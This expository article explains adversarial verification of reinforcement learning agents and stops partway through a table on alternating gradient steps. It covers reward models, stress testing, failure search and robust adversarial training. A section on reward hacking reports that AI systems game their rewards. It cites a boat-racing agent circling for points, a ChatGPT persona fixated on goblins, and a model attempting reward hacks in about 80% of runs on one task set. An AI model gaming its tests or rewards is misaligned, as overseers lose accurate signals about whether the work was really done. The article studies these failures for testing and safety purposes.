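# Adversarial verification of decisions in reinforcement learning agents

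## How reinforcement learning agents are trained and what an adversarial check adds

Adversarial verification checks a machine learning system using a second algorithm, called the adversary, that is rewarded for finding the system's faults. The system being checked is usually a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions, like a robot controller, or to write outputs, like a language model. The adversary may search for situations in which the agent fails, or it may point out an error in what the agent has written. Engineers can use the findings to test the agent, set its reward or correct its training.

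The term "adversarial verification" has no settled meaning. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, used it in *Using RL's exploitation to debug* (Interconnects, October 2022) to describe using reinforcement learning to find the failure modes of an existing system. His example is a factory robot that moves objects from a pile onto a conveyor belt. The adversary sets the contents of the pile and the speed of the belt, then observes how the robot reacts. Its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Lambert's list of related work includes adaptive stress testing, which Lipkis and Agogino describe in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023) as a search through simulated disturbances for the most likely way a system can fail.

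In a wider sense, the term also covers critics, which are adversaries that read an agent's output and describe what is wrong with it. "Verifier" alone often has a different meaning. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, uses it for a system that breaks the record of a finished agent run into claims, checks them and issues a verdict with the evidence attached. Formal verification is also different from an adversarial check because it proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set. An adversarial check can only find failures, and finding none does not prove that there are none.

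### States, rewards and the value estimator

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". Early in training, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings about. Over many episodes, the algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to reward.

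What counts is the reward over a whole episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later ones count for less, and the agent's objective is the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}R_{T-1}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counted from zero, and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose the heater warms the room by two degrees a step, and the room loses two degrees a step without it. Starting from 65°F, the policy above produces temperatures of 65, 67, 69, 71 and 69, for rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 2.20. A policy that never turns the heater off overshoots to 73 at the last step, and its return is only 1.54. In a real room, someone occasionally opens a window, so the same policy gets different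 returns on different days. Training raises the average return. A rare disaster may barely change that average, since a policy that fails completely one day in a thousand loses only about 0.1% of its expected return.

Many algorithms train the policy, called the "actor", alongside a "critic" that predicts the return the agent will collect from a given state. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic as evaluating the actor's choices, which can suggest that it looks for faults, so "value estimator" is a safer name. Training minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the return that actually followed. If it predicts 1.5 for the thermostat at 65°F and the return is 2.2, the algorithm uses the difference of 0.7 to make the actions taken more probable and to move the prediction up towards 2.2. Using this difference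 usually makes learning steadier than using raw returns, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains.

No part of this arrangement is designed to find faults. The value estimator is trained only to predict accurately, so a perfect one has zero error whether the agent performs well or badly, and it isn't rewarded when the agent fails. It also doesn't choose the agent's situations and learns only from the states the agent visits, so its predictions don't reflect failures that never came up in training. Some algorithms don't use a value estimator at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, instead samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average.

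### Where a language model's reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise that score. The prompt serves as the state and the whole answer as the action, and the episode normally ends there, with one reward and no discounting. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

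In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares answers in place of human raters. Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, a method in which the judging model receives a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that better fits the principles. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. Language models also tend to prefer their own answers to other models'. Consistent bias is arguably worse for training than noise, because noise averages out over many comparisons, while bias steadily moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

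Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that tests for correctness. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it receives a reward of 1 for a final answer of 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. Lambert's example is a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, tested at positions 0, 1 and 10. A function that merely stores the three expected answers would also pass. When the model works as an agent with tools, it may take many steps before it receives this single reward, so its training is again somewhat like the thermostat's loop.

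### The KL penalty and reward hacking

RLHF usually includes a term that keeps the trained policy near its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy gives high probability to outputs that were unlikely under the old one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and training raises the probability of the first from 0.2 under the reference policy to 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.83. If the first answer receives a reward of 1 and the second 0, the shift adds 0.6 to the expected reward. The penalty for the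 shift is about 0.08 with $\beta = 0.1$, well below that gain, but 0.83 with $\beta = 1$, which exceeds it.

The penalty limits how far training can optimise for a flawed reward, but it does not fix the reward. Many developers of reasoning models have removed it, including the teams behind Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Lambert writes that they did so because training runs had become longer and because rewards from correctness tests had proved less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Without the penalty, training depends more on the accuracy of the checker, the program or judge whose verdict sets the reward.

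Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality the designers meant to measure stays the same or falls. The standard example comes from Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. A value estimator would not have flagged this behavior, because an accurate one predicts a high score for the lagoon.

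Language models also exploit learned rewards and tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI built a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona that happened to score mentions of goblins highly. Several versions of ChatGPT then became fixated on goblins. The survey makes rewards from correctness tests look less safe than Lambert's account does. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. This rate applies only to that task set. Instructions are a poor remedy. In a 2025 METR test, the rate of hacking was 80% both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat."

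### The agent and its adversary as a game

Game theory is the usual way to describe an adversary's purpose. A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose Lambert's conveyor-belt robot has two grips and the adversary can send two kinds of pile. The table gives the robot's expected reward for each combination, in invented numbers. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's.

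| | Heavy objects | Fragile objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm grip** | 8 | 2 |
| **Gentle grip** | 4 | 6 |

Ordinary training draws piles from a fixed mixture instead of letting an adversary choose them. If 80% of the piles are heavy, the firm grip earns an average reward of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and the gentle grip earns 4.4, so the robot learns to grip firmly every time. An adversary that can choose the pile then sends only fragile objects, and the reward drops to 2.

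The minimax objective builds that response into the goal. It asks for the policy that does best against whichever adversary is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\alpha)]$$

where $\alpha$ is the adversary's strategy and $R$ the agent's return. A robot that must settle on one grip can guarantee itself 2 with the firm grip and 4 with the gentle one. It does better by mixing. If it grips firmly a quarter of the time, it earns 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 against heavy objects and 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5 against fragile ones, so no choice of pile can push it below 5. The adversary, for its part, can hold the robot to 5 by sending each kind of pile half the time, since both grips then average 5. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game for two players has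 one, provided the players may randomise. At that point the maximum of the minimum equals the minimum of the maximum, so it makes no difference which player commits first.

On the original mixture of piles, the minimax policy earns a reward of 5, compared with 6.8 for the always-firm policy. Whether the protection is worth losing 1.8 depends on how often piles of fragile objects occur in practice and how much breakages reduce the reward. The minimax objective accounts for the size of that reduction but not for how often fragile piles occur.

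*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines exploitability, which measures how far two strategies are from equilibrium. It is half the difference between the most the agent could earn against the current adversary and the least to which any adversary could hold the current agent. With the robot always gripping firmly and the adversary always sending heavy objects, this is (8 − 2)/2 = 3; at the equilibrium it is zero. The worst adversary can be read from a payoff table, but for a neural network that acts over thousands of steps, finding it is hard in general, so researchers approximate it by training another reinforcement learning agent. A weak approximation makes the system under test look more robust than it is. DeepMind (2019) reported that many models, mostly image classifiers, had looked robust under weak attacks and then scored essentially 0% under stronger ones.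 Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium that von Neumann's theorem guarantees exists, because two networks that learn against each other by small steps can circle it without settling.

### Four questions about any adversary

Adversarial verification methods differ in what the adversary sees, what it may change or say, who decides whether it is right, and how the verdict is used.

Lipkis and Agogino note that adaptive stress testing requires little knowledge of the system under test, so the adversary can treat that system as a black box and observe its behaviour. Other adversaries have access to the agent's network weights and can use them to compute the most damaging change to an input. A critic is given the finished text and sometimes the reasoning that led to it.

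How informative a failure is depends on what the adversary is allowed to change. An adversary without limits will give the robot an object that no gripper could lift, and Lambert expects this result and finds it "not that interesting". Adaptive stress testing avoids much of this problem by favoring failures that are likely to occur. For a critic, the limits apply to what it may state, such as one specific fault or a long argument.

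In a simulator, it is easy to decide whether the adversary is right because the program records whether the object fell, but an essay comes with no such record. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that open-ended writing has to meet many criteria, often unstated, and that checking an answer against all of them takes too much work. Their critic picks a criterion that the answer probably fails, and a separate checker tests only that one. If the checker is a language model or a person, the critic may earn reward for a false accusation that the checker believes, which is reward hacking by the adversary. Lambert's minus sign, which rewards the adversary with the negative of the agent's score, has a different weakness. In CoastRunners, such an adversary would look for courses on which the boat scores badly and would miss the reward hacking in the lagoon, where the boat scores very well. Exposing reward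 hacking therefore requires a check that doesn't rely on the reward in question.

Engineers may use the verdict as a list of faults to repair, as Lambert intended. They may also use it as the agent's reward, or add the situations the adversary found to the training data. However, a robotics researcher who commented on Lambert's post suggested that for systems such as self-driving cars, better coverage of rare cases could be more useful than a supply of the hardest ones.

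## Searching for the situations in which an agent fails

An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a $(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or about 90%, chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about 30,000 episodes, roughly three divided by the failure rate. By the same rule, after 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than about 3 times in 1,000, a limit thirty times the true rate.

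Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, apply this arithmetic to a self-driving car. Suppose its maker decides that one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. Confirming that by random driving takes at least 100 million miles, and 95% confidence requires about 300 million miles without a crash.

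An adversary that picks the tests can find failures much faster than random testing. Suppose an agent fails only in the hardest 1% of starting conditions, and in only 1 of every 100 episodes there, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Random testing needs 10,000 episodes on average to find a failure, but an adversary that tests only the hard conditions needs 100. However, the adversary must know which conditions are hard before it has seen the agent fail. The 1% failure rate it measures is also 100 times higher than the rate in ordinary use.

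### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tackled both problems. One of their test agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three falls, too few to train a classifier to recognize dangerous starting poses.

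They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. Training had already produced a record of each episode's starting condition and outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed constantly, and trained a neural network on the rest to predict the probability of failure. The network's inputs included training progress and noise level, so it could distinguish a weak version of the agent from a strong one.

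The method assumes that the finished agent fails under much the same starting conditions as its predecessors, only less often. If so, predicted failure probabilities that are too high or too low overall do little harm, because doubling every probability, for example, leaves the order of the starting conditions unchanged. But the predictor cannot learn a kind of failure that the predecessors never showed.

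The adversary draws a batch of starting conditions from the natural distribution, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. It runs the agent only on the condition with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. Scoring a condition takes almost no computation compared with running an episode. Every test is also possible in ordinary use, because the conditions come from the natural distribution.

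The driving agent had to steer around randomly shaped tracks in a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table shows how much testing it took to find one failure (the median over five agents) and to estimate the failure rate reliably, meaning within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Episodes to find a failure, random testing** | 1,000 | 110,000 |
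| **Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor** | 5 | 33 |
| **Median speed-up** | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| **Episodes for a reliable estimate, random testing** | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| **Episodes for a reliable estimate, with the predictor** | 750 | 15,000 |
| **Speed-up** | 14 times | 34 times |

The gain in computing time is smaller because it includes training the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the predictor took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, making it about 61 times faster overall. A simpler adversary, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during the agent's training, often beat random testing on the humanoid. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, since an agent can learn to handle its old failures and still have others.

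### Correcting for the choice of tests

The speed-ups for estimation are smaller because the adversary now has to cover every kind of failure instead of finding just one. It also has to undo its own bias. Importance sampling, a standard technique in statistics, does this by giving each test a weight. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of starting condition $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the adversary picks it, the estimated failure rate is

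$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

where $X_t$ is the condition in test $t$, $n$ is the number of tests, and $C_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. A condition that the adversary picks ten times too often counts for a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel on average. The estimate is unbiased for any $q$ that gives some chance to every condition from which the agent can fail.

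The choice of $q$ affects how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to the next. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the true probability of failure from $x$. They don't know $f$, so they use the predictor in its place. The procedure draws conditions from the natural distribution, keeps each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the agent only on those it keeps. The weight of each test is then $Z/\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over the natural distribution and can be computed without running any episodes.

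Suppose 1% of tracks have sharp bends, and the predictor gives a failure probability of 1 in 100 on those and 1 in a million on the others. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, so $Z$ = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. About half of the tracks that the procedure keeps have sharp bends. If the predictor is right, 1,000 tests produce about five failures, all on sharp bends. Each has a weight of 0.00199/0.1 = 0.0199, so the estimate is 5 × 0.0199/1,000, or about 1 in 10,000, which is correct. 1,000 random tests would most likely produce no failures.

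Suppose the predictor is wrong about the easy tracks, and the agent fails on them once in 5,000 runs. The true failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000. Around 500 of the tests are on easy tracks, and nine times out of ten the agent fails none of them, so the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. In most of the remaining cases the agent fails once, that failure has a weight of 1.99, and the estimate rises to about 21 in 10,000. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably underestimate the failure rate by a factor of three.

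Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure, which is the safer direction. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using those results if they show several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. In their two simulators, the estimates converged on the true failure rates, which they measured separately with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

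They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at even intervals during training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. With the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected. The last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training. Failures this rare hardly affect the average return, so training does little to remove them.

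### Adaptive stress testing

The adversary of Uesato and colleagues makes a single choice before the episode begins. Many failures, however, take a sequence of events, such as a turn by one aircraft just as another starts to climb. In adaptive stress testing, the adversary is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and it chooses a disturbance at every step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its goal as the most likely path to a failure:

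$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The probability $p$ comes from a model of the environment, which engineers can fit to recorded data.

The reward turns this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. At each step the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance, which is lower for less likely events. At the end it receives a bonus if the system has failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the closest that two aircraft came to each other, so paths that come closer to failure are penalized less. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one receives the highest reward. Suppose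 the adversary can bring down a drone with one violent gust of probability 0.001 or with three moderate gusts of probability 0.2 each. The violent gust reduces its reward by 6.9 and the three moderate gusts reduce it by 4.8 in total, so it learns to use the moderate gusts, which together are eight times as likely.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure path. This does not limit their total probability, which may be high if a system has thousands of failure paths, each slightly less likely than the most likely one. Adaptive stress testing therefore shows engineers what to fix but does not estimate how often the system fails. The limit holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can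 settle on a local one.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. The adversary worked around this by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The same seeds reproduced the same flight, so the search could replay them to return to any promising moment, then try new seeds from there.

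A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. These figures are not accident rates, because the encounters started from positions that were already likely to lead to a conflict, and most failures required very unusual flying.

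Some of the failures were still informative. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower towards the one above. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and closed in on one another without separating vertically. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

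Lee and colleagues also built a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards the adversary for a failure in the first and a wide miss in the second. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, over 2,700 starting positions, and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Several paths often shared a starting position, so it is arguably fairer to compare the number of positions, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

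Counts like these partly reflect how easy the failures are to find, so they are not enough on their own to determine which system is safer. Here they are consistent with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The search also helped explain where the newer system is weaker. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The results were part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

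A search of this kind needs thousands of simulated runs, which takes a lot of computation when the simulator is detailed. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search in a faster, less accurate simulator, then use the failures they find to guide a search in an accurate one. The second search starts just before the crash and moves its starting point back step by step as it succeeds. If it repeatedly fails to reproduce the crash, the method rejects the failure as a product of the fast simulator's errors. In their first three case studies, with a car approaching a crosswalk, this took between 6% and 44% of the accurate-simulator steps that a direct search needed, not counting the steps in the fast simulator.

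### Repeated and unavoidable failures

No system could have prevented some of the aircraft failures that Lee and colleagues found, such as when a pilot suddenly dives at another aircraft just as the two are about to pass. The problem is worse in traffic, where a pedestrian can always walk into a car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find such unavoidable collisions and finds the same failure repeatedly. In one experiment, two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. The search returned 25 failures, the maximum they had asked for, and in all 25 a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

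They proposed two changes to the reward. The first uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that specify, for example, how hard a car must brake once the gap ahead becomes unsafe. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a set share of the episode. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, most collisions under the original reward were not the car's fault. Under the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor noise led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

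The second change gives the adversary a larger reward for a failure whose path differs from the paths of failures it has already found. With this reward, the two-car experiment produced 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. This is a clear improvement, although most of the failures were still unhelpful. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

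The first change also has a drawback, which is that the search will miss collisions that the driving rules permit if those rules are too lenient. Corso and colleagues set the car's allowed response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay. They advise choosing such parameters carefully in industrial use because the parameters affect which failures the search finds.

### Returning the failures to training

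These methods, the first of which was adaptive stress testing in 2015, date from 2021 or earlier and were meant mainly for testing. More recent work trains the agent on the failures found. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, for a simulated ship that had to reach a goal while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Falsification means searching for a situation in which a system breaks a formally stated rule.

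The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which gives each rule a numerical score. The score is positive if the ship obeys the rule and negative if it does not, and its size shows by how much. For instance, once a crossing encounter has lasted a minute, the ship that must give way has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees. A ship that is 5 degrees short when the time runs out scores about −6, because it would need some 6 more seconds at its fastest rate of turn. A rule about encounters holds trivially if the ships never meet, so the search first steers the other ship into an encounter and then tries to lower the score.

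The other ship must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the agent's fault. This excludes unavoidable failures in advance but limits the method to two ships, because with three or more the rules can conflict and the agent may have no lawful option.

In every round of training, the search generates 16 new scenarios against the current version of the agent, with at most 320 trials for each. The scenarios go into a pool of 1,024, from which the oldest are dropped, and the agent trains on random draws from it. Each scenario comes from a fresh numerical search, so no opponent learns alongside the agent. Müller and colleagues tried three search algorithms, with ten training runs for each, and compared them with an agent trained on random traffic. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the three algorithms.

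| | Trained on random traffic | Trained on falsifying scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Random traffic: rules obeyed when they applied** | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| **Random traffic: rules obeyed in all scenarios** | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| **Random traffic: goal reached** | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| **Adversarial scenarios: rules obeyed when they applied** | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The first and last rows show a large gain in obedience, but the middle two are less favorable. The agents trained on falsifying scenarios got into encounters in 33% to 38% of the random scenarios, compared with 21% for the other agent, so the share of all random scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The share in which the ship reached its goal dropped by around 30 percentage points. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between giving way and making progress, and their example runs show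 the retrained ship making wider turns. The adversarial test scenarios came from the pools used to train the falsification-driven agents, which favors those agents in the last row. On the other hand, Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for the comparison agent and reused them for the rest.

Ordinary falsification records that a rule was broken but not why. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that the cause matters for retraining. Two collisions may look the same from outside when the driving model detected the hazard late in one and was slow to choose which way to steer in the other. Their system, SPHINX, diagnoses the cause of a failure before generating new scenarios.

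SPHINX begins by running the driving model in a simulator and scoring each video frame for signs of trouble. The score rises if the model relies on irrelevant parts of the image, if its choice of controls is uncertain, or if its steering and braking change abruptly. A vision-language model then examines the video around the highest-scoring frames and describes what went wrong. A language model turns this diagnosis into a plan for a new scene, which SPHINX converts into a program for the simulator. SPHINX repairs or rejects scenes that break the laws of physics or the rules of traffic, make a crash unavoidable for any driver, or no longer provoke the diagnosed fault. It adds the remaining scenes to the training data.

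In one case, the original model detected a car coming the wrong way but kept the throttle open and braked only in the last frame before the collision. After retraining, it released the throttle and braked steadily well before the cars met.

Do and colleagues tested four driving models on five kinds of dangerous scene, such as a sudden cut-in or a wrong-way driver. Before retraining, the models completed 22% to 37% of the scenes on average without an infraction. After retraining with SPHINX, a scenario generator that uses language models, they completed 86% to 93%. After retraining with two earlier generators of this kind, they completed 42% to 54% (ChatScene) and 58% to 70% (LLM-Attacker).

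These gains are large, but the test somewhat favours SPHINX. The researchers pooled the three generators' scenes to make the test set, so each retrained model was tested on some scenes from its own generator. They report no results for ordinary traffic, where the main drawback appeared in the ship study. They also don't test SPHINX without the diagnosis, so the improvement could come partly from filtering out impossible scenes. SPHINX retrains each model by that model's usual method, which for some of them is imitation of recorded driving. The results therefore support diagnosing failures before retraining, but they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

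### Why an empty search does not prove safety

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They write that either none was reachable from the starting position or the search missed it. The search found near collisions in more of the encounters when they gave it more computing time, so a tester who stopped earlier would have missed some.

An adversarial search that finds no failures is in one respect less informative than random testing that finds none. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can put an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The same number of adversarial trials gives no such limit, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a failure that existed. The weights of Uesato and colleagues make it possible to estimate the rate again, but a single run can be badly wrong if the predictor misses some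 of the situations in which the agent fails, as the example of the easy tracks showed.

These searches can also find only the failures that their simulators can produce. Lee and colleagues assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who comply perfectly after a fixed delay, so their search could not find a failure that depends on a faulty altitude reading or on a pilot who ignores the instruction. Formal verification has a similar limit, because engineers often have to simplify a large system before they can verify it, as Lee and colleagues note.

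Retraining an agent on its failures doesn't stop it from failing either. The best of the falsification-driven ships still broke the rules in more than a quarter of the adversarial encounters. To guarantee that a ship complies, Müller and colleagues recommend adding a separate safeguard that can overrule the agent.

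## Training an agent against an opponent that learns

Müller and colleagues ran a new search for every ship scenario, so their adversary carried nothing over between scenarios. The adversary can instead be a second neural network that trains alongside the agent. As the agent learns to handle one kind of disturbance, the adversary searches for another.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

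In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies trained in a simulator to work on real robots, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulator's. Engineers can vary these values during training, but they can't list every way a simulator is wrong. Pinto and colleagues treat each error as an extra force. A floor with more friction than expected, for example, affects a walking robot much like a push against the motion of its feet. An agent that copes with well-chosen pushes in the simulator should therefore cope with many of the simulator's errors.

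The adversary chooses the pushes. At each step, both networks observe the state $s_t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the adversary chooses a force $b_t$. The agent receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which gives the minimax objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\alpha$ the adversary's. Both networks start with random weights. The algorithm trains the agent for a number of updates while the adversary stays frozen, then trains the adversary while the agent stays frozen, and repeats the cycle. If the adversary never changed, the agent could simply learn to resist its particular pushes.

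The engineers decide where the adversary can push and how hard. On a two-legged walker it pushes both feet, and on the "half-cheetah", a two-dimensional runner with two legs, it also pushes the torso. With a maximum force of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast. The agent could have countered a push from the front by braking, but this push forced it to speed up even more to keep the pole upright, and it risked running out of track.

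For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without it. The table shows the average reward of the best policy of each kind when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Half-cheetah** | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| **Two-legged walker** | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| **Four-legged "ant"** | 5,299 | 5,482 |
| **One-legged hopper** | 3,614 | 3,590 |
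| **Swimmer** | 358 | 354 |
| **Pole on a cart** | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The gains are modest, at 3% to 8% on three tasks, and the hopper and the swimmer did about 1% worse. The tests under changed conditions are more relevant to the method's purpose. When Pinto and colleagues altered the mass and friction of the hopper and the half-cheetah, the policies trained with an adversary scored higher for most combinations. They also did better against a new adversary trained against the finished policy. But that adversary was similar to the ones in training, so the test is weak evidence of how the policies would handle other kinds of disturbance.

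### Why taking turns need not lead to equilibrium

Pinto and colleagues repeat their cycle "until convergence", but it isn't guaranteed to converge. A small game shows why. The agent picks a number $x$, the adversary picks a number $y$, and the agent's reward is $xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by changing only its own number.

If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$, the agent increases $x$ by $\eta y$ and the adversary decreases $y$ by $\eta x$, because the reward's derivative is $y$ with respect to $x$ and $x$ with respect to $y$. The table shows their moves starting from $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$. On the left, both players move at once. On the right, the agent moves first and the adversary responds to the new $x$.

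| Step | Both at once: $x$, $y$ | Distance from equilibrium | Taking turns: $x$, $y$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00, −0.50 | 1.12 | 1.00, −0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75, −1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75, −0.88 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.25, −1.38 | 1.40 | 0.31, −1.03 | 1.08 |
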